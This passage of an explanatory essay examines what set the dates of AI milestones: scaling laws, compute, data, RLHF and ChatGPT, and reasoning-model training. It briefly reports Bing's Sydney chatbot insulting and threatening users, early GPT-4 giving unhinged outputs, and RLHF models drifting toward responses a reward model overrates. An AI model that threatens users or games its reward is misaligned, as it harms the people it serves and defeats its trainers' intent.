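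ConvS2S is better evidence that the wait would have been short. It could train in parallel, had already beaten a leading recurrent system at translation, and was developed independently of the transformer. Nobody has measured how well it would have scaled if thousands of researchers had spent the following years improving it.

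## Did scaling recipes, data or computing power set the dates?

In May 2020, almost three years after the transformer appeared, OpenAI published GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters. It was at least ten times as large as any earlier language model that used all its parameters for every word. To build it, OpenAI needed enough chips, enough text and a reason, such as a scaling law, to think that such a large model would be worth its cost.

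### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size, its training data or its compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a transformer's loss falls as a power of each. When text is plentiful and training is long, the loss of a model with N parameters is:

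L(N) = (k / N)^0.076

Here k is a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whether the model starts with a million parameters or a billion. The power for compute is 0.050, so using ten times as much in the best way lowers the loss by about 11%. These gains are small but very regular, and some of the trends held over a ten-million-fold range.

A laboratory can use the formula to decide whether to pay for a large run. It trains a series of small models, extends the line and estimates the large model's loss. It can also use the formula to decide how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training text. Training compute is about 6ND, where D is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training text. Twice the compute is enough for a model twice as large or for twice as much text, but not both.

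OpenAI could use a scaling law to forecast that GPT-3 would have a lower loss than GPT-2, meaning it would predict text better, but not that anyone would want to use it. Dario Amodei, who worked on both models at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* that loss is sometimes predictable to several significant figures. He said it was much harder to predict when a model would learn arithmetic or programming.

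### Three versions of the recipe

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured scaling two years before Kaplan and colleagues, in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained models on larger and larger parts of datasets for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. The training took about 50 years of graphics chip time. In all four fields, error fell as a power of the amount of data. The language models were all recurrent networks, and for those that predicted whole words, ten times as much text lowered the loss by about 14%. They suggested using such curves to work out the compute needed for a given accuracy.

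Kaplan and colleagues repeated the exercise with transformers and found that, for a compute budget C, the best model size grows in proportion to C^0.73 and the amount of text to C^0.27. With 100 times as much compute, a laboratory should train a model 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data."

This division turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, most of them with more than 500 million parameters, and fitted a formula with three parts:

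L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of text grows. Minimizing the loss for a fixed amount of compute, 6ND, showed that the best model size and the best amount of text each grow as compute raised to a power close to 0.5, and two other methods agreed. With 100 times as much compute, a laboratory should therefore train a model about ten times as large on about ten times as much text. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter.

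Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used as much compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, but did better on a large range of tests. A later replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), disputes how precise Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates were.

Part of the earlier error came from a shortcut. Developers train a model by adjusting it in steps that shrink on a schedule. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models and judged shorter runs by readings taken partway through longer ones. But a model partway through a long schedule does worse than one whose schedule ends at that point, so the readings made short training look less effective than it was. Many of their models were also very small, and the best division changes slightly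 with size.

The correction to the scaling recipe was worth less than a year of growth in compute, by the figures in the last section. It might not even have helped GPT-3 that much. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the best model for GPT-3's compute would have had about 51 billion parameters and been trained on about a trillion tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that OpenAI had prepared about 500 billion tokens. To train the better model in 2020, OpenAI would have had to filter more of the web or repeat much of its text.

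The best recipe also depends on the milestone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. Many developers now train smaller models on far more tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run.

### Would OpenAI have trained GPT-3 anyway?

Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws only four months before GPT-3 appeared, but they had their results earlier, and all ten of them also worked on GPT-3. Anthropic, which several of the people involved later founded, dates the scaling laws to 2019 in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) and describes the effort to train GPT-3 as "justified in part by these results".

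The scaling results certainly influenced GPT-3's design. Brown and colleagues credit them for the decision to train much larger models on many fewer tokens than usual. A smaller version of GPT-3, with about 3 billion parameters, took as much compute as the earlier RoBERTa-Large, which had 355 million. By the later rule, the best size for that budget was about 6 billion. Kaplan and colleagues were therefore right that people were training models that were too small, but for bigger budgets they recommended models that were too large.

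It is less clear that OpenAI needed these results to want a very large model, because both of Amodei's accounts place the belief in scaling before the paper. He told Patel that the belief formed between 2014 and 2017, beginning with speech recognition at Baidu, where adding layers, data or training time kept helping in the same regular way. GPT-1, in 2018, made him confident that this would work for language. In *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), he instead names GPT-2, in 2019, as the decisive moment.

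But these are memories from 2023, when scaling had already succeeded. At the time of GPT-3, even OpenAI was cautious. Its press statement about the model included the sentence "we are probably approaching the limits of scaling."

Other companies were also building larger models. The biggest transformer language models grew from 100 million parameters in 2018 through 1.5, 8 and 11 billion to 17 billion in early 2020. At that pace, a model of GPT-3's size would have arrived within about a year. But the trend might have stopped. Brown and colleagues mention researchers who noted that doubling model size had raised one test score by only 1.5% and argued against making hardware and datasets many times larger.

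*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, which appeared in September 2019, was a near substitute for the scaling results of Kaplan and colleagues, who acknowledge that it makes similar predictions about model size and data. Without Kaplan and colleagues' work, a model like GPT-3 would probably have come between a few months and a year later. This is a guess, because it depends on whether somebody at OpenAI or elsewhere would have paid for such a big jump without the scaling curves.

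An even earlier scaling law would probably have done little to make giant language models arrive sooner. Hestness and colleagues had published one by the end of 2017, and nobody responded by training a giant language model in 2018. One obstacle was that such a model doesn't fit on a single chip. At two bytes each, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes, more than ten times the memory of each chip OpenAI used.

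Developers therefore had to split a model across many chips without leaving most of them idle. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists the main methods with their dates. A method for putting different layers on different chips came out in November 2018, and one for splitting individual layers followed in September 2019. GPT-3's developers used both kinds of splitting, on a cluster that Microsoft provided.

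These dates make it more likely that GPT-3 was delayed by a lack of splitting methods and hardware than by a lack of scaling laws. However, engineers write software for splitting a model when they want to train one that doesn't fit on one device, so the software might have come sooner if somebody had wanted a giant model in 2018.

### Ideas that waited for hardware

In the essay "The Bitter Lesson", the AI pioneer Richard Sutton argued that breakthroughs have more often come from simple methods that can use more compute than from building human knowledge into programs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites the essay in explaining why AI companies spend so much on chips. Several of the simple methods are decades old:

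| Idea | Well-known early version | A large success | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, which works out how to adjust each connection after an error | 1986 | AlexNet, 2012 | 26 years |
| Convolutional networks | 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 | 23 years |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | Very large language models, 2017 | 26 years |
| LSTM | 1997 | Neural translation, 2014 | 17 years |

AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on two graphics chips, won an image recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. If the compute available for a given price doubles every two years, it grows about 8,000-fold in 26 years, so a network like AlexNet would have been far too expensive to train in 1986.

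If somebody had popularised backpropagation in 1984 instead of 1986, AlexNet probably still would have come in 2012, after 28 years instead of 26. When an idea needs more compute than people can afford, publishing it earlier makes the wait longer, unless people use the time to reduce the compute it needs or someone buys more chips because it looks promising.

The length of the wait depends on how fast compute grows. Suppose an idea needs 1,000 times as much compute as anyone can afford. If affordable compute doubles every two years, the wait is about 20 years. If it grows at the recent rate for notable AI models, a factor of 4.1 a year, the wait is less than five years.

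Hardware alone doesn't explain each wait. AlexNet also needed ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that appeared in 2009, and by 2012 researchers had found better ways to train networks with many layers. They found some of these by experimenting with smaller networks, which required backpropagation. Banks were already using convolutional networks to read cheques in the 1990s, and that milestone might well have come sooner if the idea had come earlier.

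### Which ideas need large compute?

If an idea shows its value only in large models, researchers who test it on small ones may reject it. Hestness and colleagues thought this risk was modest. In their experiments, a better design lowered the whole error curve without changing its slope, so the best design on a small dataset should also have been the best on a large one. But they mostly compared recurrent networks with one another. Gundlach and colleagues later found that the transformer's curve is steeper than the LSTM's, so a small test would have understated the transformer's advantage.

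Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sort advances by this property. A compute-independent advance helps about equally at every scale, while a compute-dependent one does little or even harm in small models and pays off in large ones. They estimated the compute-equivalent gain of each from published results:

| Advance | Type | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 |
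| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11 |
| Sparse attention, which compares each word with only some of the others | Dependent | 4.8–7 |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory | Dependent | About 1 in training |
| Rotary embeddings, a way of encoding word order | Independent | 1.7 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run attention on a chip | Independent | 1, but 2–4 times faster |

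Multi-query attention is an example of an idea with float. When it came out in 2019, it made little difference to training, but it let a model generate text about 12 times faster in one test. Developers were slow to adopt it because memory was not yet a serious problem. It became common when models and the texts they handled grew much larger.

Sanderson and colleagues then trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. In the smaller model, layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together gave a gain of 3.48. Multi-query attention had a gain of 0.67 and sparse attention 0.52, so both made training less efficient. In the larger model, their gains rose to 0.93 and 0.96.

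The experiment supports the distinction only weakly. The combined gain of the supposedly independent advances fell to 1.80 in the larger model, when it should have stayed about the same at every scale. Sparse attention also reached a lower loss than the baseline in that model, which should have given a gain above 1 by the paper's own definition. The experiment did not test the two biggest advances, the transformer and mixture of experts. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments are better evidence on the transformer. Its gain was about 8 even in very small models, so a small test would have revealed it.

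Josephson, who helped carry out this work, discusses it in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), an article for the research organisation Epoch AI. The article concludes that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total gain, so AI systems that improve AI software could soon run short of compute for testing their best ideas. If the gains multiply and we compare them on a logarithmic scale, the share is smaller, at nearly 90% using the middle of each range in the table.

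Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could improve itself, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of the best chips. If so, spotting a good idea takes less compute than a full-sized run, but far more than most outsiders have.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, is the usual example of methods making up for a lack of chips. Its final training run took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections for the Chinese market. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which Sanderson and colleagues rate as similar to DeepSeek-V3 or worse, took about 30.84 million hours on H100s. That is about 11 times as many chip-hours, a difference equivalent to about 1.7 years of recent growth in compute.

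Better methods explain only part of this, because the chips and training data also differed. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, and the hours leave out earlier experiments. DeepSeek's success also doesn't show that it had enough compute. Its chief executive said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", and some of its most useful methods, such as mixture of experts, work best in very large models.

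Barnett measured the compute that researchers used to develop each of 36 innovations in the pretraining of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nine needed a negligible amount of calculation, though some of those still needed a large cluster for testing. About half would have been possible if researchers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips.

Training the original transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. The Chinchilla scaling experiments took about 10²³, roughly 2,600 times as many and around a third of what GPT-3 needed. There was enough computing power to train the transformer years earlier, but nobody would have paid for Chinchilla's experiments in 2017.

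Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the true amounts of compute were higher. But researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount required grew by a factor of 2.53 a year.

Barnett's results are compatible with Josephson's, because an idea can take little compute to invent and still need a lot of compute to be useful. A carefully drawn graph would have one node for the transformer and another for a transformer large enough to be useful, with an arrow from large-scale compute only to the second.

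### Was it the data instead?

Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* argues that each big step came from a new source of data. AlexNet used ImageNet, transformers used text from the web, learning from human feedback used people's ratings, and reasoning models used problems whose answers a program can check. The essay also argues that the underlying methods all existed by the 1990s, and that without AlexNet or the transformer, some other design would have learned from the same data.

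The best evidence for the argument that data set the dates is a project in which researchers spent about a year adjusting a state-space model until it matched a transformer trained on the same text. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula supports part of the argument, because it implies that a dataset limits what a model of a given kind can learn from it. If the number of training tokens, D, is fixed, no increase in model size can bring the loss below E + B / D^β, where E, B and β are fitted constants.

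But a limit on what is possible doesn't determine when somebody reaches it. If only data had been missing, it would not have mattered that the LSTM needed much more compute on the same text.

Most of the data in these examples also existed well before the breakthrough. The web was over 20 years old when OpenAI trained GPT-2, and programs that can check arithmetic or computer code are much older. People's judgements have always been available to anyone willing to pay for them. Judged by how long they sat unused, these sources had plenty of float. ImageNet is the best example of data setting the date, since AlexNet followed it by only three years, but somebody first had to believe that millions of labelled pictures were worth collecting.

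Turning a source into a usable dataset also takes judgement and technique. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages that some Reddit users had linked to and others had rated highly enough. For GPT-3, it started with 45 terabytes of compressed web text and kept 570 gigabytes, using software to select text that resembled good writing and remove near-copies. Even the amount worth collecting depended on the recipe. A few hundred billion tokens seemed like plenty under Kaplan and colleagues' advice but far too little under Hoffmann and colleagues'.

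The essay predicts that the next breakthrough will also come from new data, perhaps video. People upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. But the essay also predicts that Google will begin training on all of it only when models become efficient enough or computers powerful enough. If so, the data already exists, and the date depends on model efficiency or computing power.

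## Did ChatGPT have to wait for reinforcement learning from human feedback?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3. GPT-3 was a base model, which only continues text, so it might respond to a question with more questions. To make ChatGPT behave like an assistant, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had developed in 2017. RLHF helped, but people disagree about whether something else would have worked nearly as well, and about how much releasing ChatGPT later would have delayed more powerful AI.

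### How the method works

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions. They hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, and it used about 13,000 prompts.
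2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences.
3. The fine-tuned model responded to about 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored the responses. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO then adjusted the model to raise its scores.

The reward model gives each response a number, *r*. The gap between two numbers predicts which response a person will prefer:

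chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If responses A and B have the same score, a contractor is equally likely to prefer either one. If A scores one point higher, the chance that the contractor prefers A is 73%. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in much the same way. Ranking also uses contractors' time efficiently, because ranking nine responses produces 36 pairwise comparisons.

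A model that only tries to raise its score can drift towards strange responses that the reward model happens to overrate. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty, so that the third step maximises:

r − β log(p / p₀)

Here *p* is the probability the model now gives a response, *p₀* is the probability it gave after supervised fine-tuning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. They also mixed in some of the original training text, because reinforcement learning had made the model worse on several tests, including reading comprehension and translation.

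Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took about 0.13% as much compute as training GPT-3, and the reinforcement learning version took about 1.6%.

### From backflips to ChatGPT

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied human feedback to games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose which they preferred. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula. People had to judge less than 1% of what the system did, because the reward model scored the rest.

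Several groups trained systems on human ratings or rankings in 2011 and 2012, but on much simpler tasks than those in later work. By 2015, other researchers had shown that neural networks could learn by trial and error to maximize their scores in Atari games. Christiano and colleagues combined the two approaches about two years later, so training on human feedback probably needed better reinforcement learning before it could handle harder tasks.

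The method then took more than five years to reach the public:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Christiano and colleagues train game players and simulated robots |
| 2019 | OpenAI completes its first RLHF project on language models |
| 2020 | OpenAI trains models to write better summaries |
| Early 2022 | GPT-3.5, a better base model, finishes training |
| March 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT |
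| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

When it announced ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) said it had trained the model the same way as InstructGPT, with slightly different data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and ranked alternative replies. OpenAI repeated this process several times.

### How long did the method wait?

The best evidence that RLHF had float comes from Paul Christiano, who helped develop it. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he recalls trying the method on LSTM language models in mid-2017 with Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI. The results were too weak to justify a larger version. Christiano had hoped to finish a language project by mid-2018, but it took until 2019.

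The method therefore worked before base models were good enough for it to produce a useful assistant. Inventing it in 2015 would probably not have produced one any sooner, because language models were even weaker then. Christiano also concedes that most of the more ambitious safety methods built on RLHF didn't work well even with GPT-3. He had expected them to work on models about a hundredth of the size they turned out to need.

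The amount of float depends on the milestone. Ouyang and colleagues' smallest InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters, slightly fewer than GPT-2, yet contractors preferred its responses to those of the full GPT-3, which was over 100 times as large. RLHF could have made a model of 2019's size much better at following instructions. But such a model would have known far less than ChatGPT and probably would have attracted far fewer users.

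The float also depends on which version of the method goes into the graph. The 2017 version was ready nearly five years before GPT-3.5, but the InstructGPT version, which could handle a wide range of requests, was ready at about the same time and so had almost no float.

ChatGPT still took most of another year. John Schulman, who led its development, told Patel that the team spent the time on conversation data and on web browsing, which turned out to matter less than expected. They also let friends and family try the chatbot for a while. If InstructGPT had come earlier, the team would still have had to do this work, though they could have started some of it sooner.

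On the other hand, an earlier InstructGPT might have led to a different product. OpenAI had GPT-3 by the middle of 2020 but had no good way to make it follow instructions for more than a year. If GPT-3 was already good enough for a popular chatbot, the missing prerequisite during that time was some kind of fine-tuning. But Christiano suspects that earlier chatbots failed mainly because their base models were much weaker than GPT-3.5. If so, better fine-tuning would have helped less.

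Schulman went further in a later interview. According to TeamDay's summary, *John Schulman*, he thinks a few people with full hindsight could have reached GPT-3.5's level in 2018 or 2019. This is hard to reconcile with the amount of hardware GPT-3 needed, unless hindsight would have greatly reduced the compute required. His scenario also supplies every missing idea at once, so it doesn't show whether RLHF was the one people were waiting for.

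### The argument between Christiano and Habryka

Christiano wrote the 2023 post to answer critics who thought that RLHF had sped up dangerous AI. He argued that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because companies could get almost the same benefit by training models to copy good examples. He also argued that as RLHF became more valuable, more people would have had a reason to develop it. His very rough guess was that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

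Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF had removed a bottleneck to selling language models, and that it was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. No independent laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own version. Anthropic had one, but many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI research, partly because it started a race between Google and Microsoft.

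ChatGPT came out two and a half years after GPT-3, and GPT-3.5 came in between. Habryka had put the gap at a year and a half, with no major updates. RLHF was therefore far from the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The longer gap strengthens his other point, since competitors had an extra year to build something similar and didn't release it.

Other groups were at least close to the idea. Ouyang and colleagues list earlier projects that used human feedback as a reward in dialogue, translation and story writing. None of these produced a general assistant, but they make it unlikely that RLHF would have stayed undiscovered for long. Christiano also thought Schulman's team would have built RLHF or something just as good. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and turned to language models because GPT-3 worked so well. Habryka was unconvinced, because Schulman also cared about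 safety and might have avoided the work if someone had argued it would speed up AI.

Without the 2017 research, somebody would probably still have applied RLHF to a large language model within a year or two of GPT-3. But the timing of RLHF matters for ChatGPT's release date only if no simpler method could have been used instead.

### Would supervised fine-tuning have been enough?

In the most direct comparison, Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the same model with only supervised fine-tuning 73% of the time. They preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt 71% of the time. Reinforcement learning clearly improved the responses, but contractors still preferred the supervised model's response in about a quarter of comparisons.

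This comparison probably understates what supervised training could have done. InstructGPT learned from the rankings as well as the demonstrations, so it drew on much more human work. With the same budget, OpenAI could have bought more demonstrations, or asked people to correct the supervised model's responses and trained it on the corrections.

Schulman told Patel something similar. He said one round of training on human-written examples would not have been enough, because a model can't always reproduce what a person would write. But several rounds, with people editing the model's responses each time, could have got "pretty close" to ChatGPT. Schulman helped invent PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, so he had little reason to play down reinforcement learning.

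The substitute he describes still needs human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Both versions did worse than the supervised model trained on the contractors' demonstrations. The public collections focused on tasks that are easy to mark, such as classification, while about 57% of customers' requests were for open-ended writing and brainstorming. Examples of good responses to realistic requests were therefore harder to replace than the reinforcement learning algorithm.

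Prompts written as instructions were also hard to collect at first. Few of GPT-3's customers wrote them, because GPT-3 did not follow instructions well, so the contractors had to invent the early ones. Once OpenAI had a basic instruction-following model, its users supplied most of the prompts for the next model.

OpenAI began selling text-davinci-002 in about March 2022 and its successor, text-davinci-003, a few days before it released ChatGPT. Both models came from GPT-3.5. OpenAI trained the first to imitate human demonstrations and the model responses that people rated most highly, and trained the second with a reward model and PPO.

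Christiano thought the improvement from 002 to 003 was real but modest. A commenter who used OpenAI's models most days had noticed a much bigger improvement from the original GPT-3 to 002, though 002 also had a better base model. Another had found 002's conversation unimpressive in small imitation games, but thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out.

These are impressions from a few users, and the two models may have had different training data. Some of the highly rated responses that 002 learned from may also have come from models that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning, so 002 doesn't clearly show how good a model could be without RLHF. Still, OpenAI was selling 002 eight months before ChatGPT came out. If OpenAI had trained it on conversations and put it on a free website, the public might have seen a somewhat worse chatbot well before November.

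In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. Willison's *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT* quotes a guess by the writer Gwern that Microsoft had licensed an advanced model before OpenAI trained it with RLHF, then hurried to launch before Google. Habryka took this as a test of the next best method, supervised training, which had produced an "economically unviable" product if the guess was right.

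Another commenter replied that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly. Sydney often repeated itself, which neither text-davinci-002 nor Google's chatbot LaMDA did, although both lacked RLHF in early 2022. Sydney also read web pages during conversations, and some users put material online to provoke it.

Schulman's recollections weaken the inference further, because an early GPT-4 could evidently misbehave even with RLHF. Microsoft later confirmed that Bing was using GPT-4, and Schulman told Patel that OpenAI's own first fine-tuned versions of the model sometimes gave "pretty unhinged outputs", even though they had been through the company's full instruction training, including reinforcement learning.

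One commenter suggested that RLHF might mainly prevent a model's bad responses and do little to improve its good ones. This would matter to a large company, which has to worry about the worst thing its chatbot might write. The suggestion is plausible, but Ouyang and colleagues' tests don't support it very well. Their supervised model was the least toxic of those they compared, although this may be because its responses were very short or made little sense.

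### Substitutes that came later

Researchers have since found ways to learn from human comparisons without reinforcement learning. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes several, including direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023. It starts from the penalised score that RLHF maximises. Mathematically, the model that maximises it gives each response a probability proportional to p₀e^(r/β), which means that:

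r = β log(p / p₀) + a constant

The constant is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two responses. Developers can therefore replace *r* with β log(p / p₀) in the formula for human preferences. They then adjust the model until the formula predicts people's choices, without a separate reward model or PPO.

This shows that learning from comparisons never strictly required reinforcement learning. It is weaker evidence that a substitute would have been ready in 2022, because the derivation begins with the formula for RLHF. If nobody had worked on RLHF, people might have taken longer to find the shortcut.

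Some substitutes also had to wait for large models. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) asks people for written comments on a response instead of a ranking. The model uses the comments to write several new versions and then learns to imitate the best one. In a test of removing offensive words from sentences, the largest GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time, and a version with about 6.7 billion parameters succeeded 8.7% of the time. The two smallest versions succeeded only about 1% of the time, so this method would have been almost useless before GPT-3.

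The same is probably true of AI feedback, in which a model judges responses in place of a person. Anthropic used it in December 2022 to train a model to be harmless, with written principles to guide the judgements, but still relied on people to judge helpfulness. Christiano recalls that he and his colleagues discussed this possibility during the early work on RLHF, having realised that a good enough model might predict people's preferences without new ratings.

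Developers now have many more options than OpenAI had in 2022. Meta used direct preference optimisation instead of PPO for its Llama 3 models in 2024. By 2026 developers were combining human examples, human and AI preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Losing PPO with human rankings today would inconvenience some of them but would hardly stop anyone from building an assistant.

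### How much did the money and attention matter?

ChatGPT had 100 million users by January 2023 (Heaven, 2023, *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from*). Christiano thought this was mainly because OpenAI had trained it to talk to ordinary users, it was easy to try, and most people had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought a chatbot trained with supervised learning on good conversations, instead of RLHF, would have had a very similar effect.

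If so, ChatGPT could have changed the course of AI even though RLHF had a good substitute. It would have done so by attracting investment, much as sales of the translation program in the invented history paid for more compute.

Habryka's $10 billion was an estimate for the whole industry, separate from Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, which Heaven also puts at $10 billion. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, and that it varied by about half from year to year. If products caused half of that variation, they accounted for $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of this. Another commenter thought the total was too high. If four big companies each spent $50 billion, each could pay for about 55,000 people and their equipment, and that many people would be a large share of its staff.

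Christiano had first objected that if ChatGPT got credit for $10 billion, the many other important events of those years would add up to far more than all the variation in investment. But he later pointed out that if investment typically varies by $100 billion, there is room for 100 independent causes that each typically move it by $10 billion. The squares of the effects add up, and 100 × 10² = 100².

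Once Christiano understood how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he was willing to accept an increase of 2% to 5%. The two then turned to time, which is easier to compare:

| Who | What would not have happened | Delay to powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

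Habryka's figure is higher because he thought ChatGPT drew in money aimed more directly at powerful AI and had a small chance of having greatly intensified the race. He also attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would put the method's effect at 4 to 8 weeks or more. If Christiano was right about the substitute, RLHF accounted for much less than half of the 1 to 4 weeks.

The release of GPT-4 gives a rough check on these numbers. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, so the excitement about ChatGPT can't have sped up its training. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. Christiano thought the public would have realised how good language models were by then at the latest. If investors had reacted the same way 15 weeks later, and everything else had moved back with them, powerful AI would have been delayed by at most 15 weeks. The delay would probably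 have been shorter, because chip factories, research and much of the spending were already under way.

This puts Habryka's range near the upper limit and makes Christiano's look more likely. The limit doesn't hold if, without ChatGPT, GPT-4 would have impressed people much less or OpenAI would have released it later. OpenAI also used RLHF on GPT-4, so the check applies to a world without ChatGPT rather than one without RLHF.

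### Would withholding the method have caused a faster jump later?

Christiano had another argument against withholding RLHF. If nobody turned base models into useful products, people would keep underestimating them. Progress would be slower for a while, then speed up abruptly once people discovered what the models could do. Investment would also start lower and then grow faster. He thought this catch-up would cancel most of the benefit of the delay.

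Suppose base models improve by one generation each year, and companies need a feedback method to turn each into an assistant. If the method arrives in year 3, the public sees the third generation that year, the fourth in year 4 and the fifth in year 5. If researchers withhold the method until year 5, the public sees no assistant before that, and the first one it sees is the fifth generation. From the fifth generation on, assistants arrive on the same dates in both cases, so the method had float for them.

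The result changes if revenue from the early assistants would have funded better base models. Without that revenue, the fifth generation might arrive in year 6, and part of the delay would last. Investors could later recover some of the lost time by spending faster. In a graph with fixed working times, though, catching up can at most restore the original date, so delaying the method can't make powerful AI arrive earlier. Christiano therefore has to argue that a more sudden change is worse, even if it comes slightly later.

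He thought so because he expected most of the valuable safety research to happen when researchers could study systems close to the dangerous ones. In the example, releasing the method in year 3 gives them two extra years with working assistants. The gain for safety would have to outweigh any time lost at the end because of the early sales. The graph can't be used to settle this, because it shows only when the assistants arrive, not how much researchers learn from them.

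This argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that others would soon have developed RLHF. If others had been only a few months behind, withholding it would have delayed only a few months of progress. A large jump could build up only if nobody else found the method or a good substitute for years, and in that case publishing it early would also have sped up AI by much more than a few days. Christiano replied to people who thought replaceable work makes no difference that "Doing things sooner matters a lot," which is true of the risks as well as the benefits.

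## What had to exist before reinforcement learning could produce reasoning models?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long working before it answers. Developers train it by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions and coding exercises, so nobody has to rate its responses as people did for ChatGPT. OpenAI announced the first public one, o1, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a maths exam for strong American high school students, at the first attempt, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, an ordinary chatbot model.

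OpenAI gave few details of the training, but the Chinese company DeepSeek gave many more when it released a rival model, R1, in January 2025. R1's training method is simple enough that somebody could have thought of it years earlier.

### How the training works

DeepSeek's cleanest experiment was R1-Zero, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. It started from the base model of DeepSeek-V3 and used no human demonstrations of reasoning. Each round of training had three steps:

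1. The model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 problems.
2. A program rewarded solutions that had the right answer, or code that passed its tests. It also gave a reward for keeping the working separate from the answer.
3. An algorithm called GRPO made the better solutions to each problem more likely and the worse ones less likely.

GRPO decides how strongly to favour a solution by comparing its reward, *r*, with the rewards of all 16 solutions to the same problem:

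advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the correctness reward alone gives each right one an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

In 10,400 rounds of training, the model wrote about 5.3 million solutions, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its written reasoning also grew much longer. Nobody had shown it how to check its steps or try another approach, but it did both more often as training went on.

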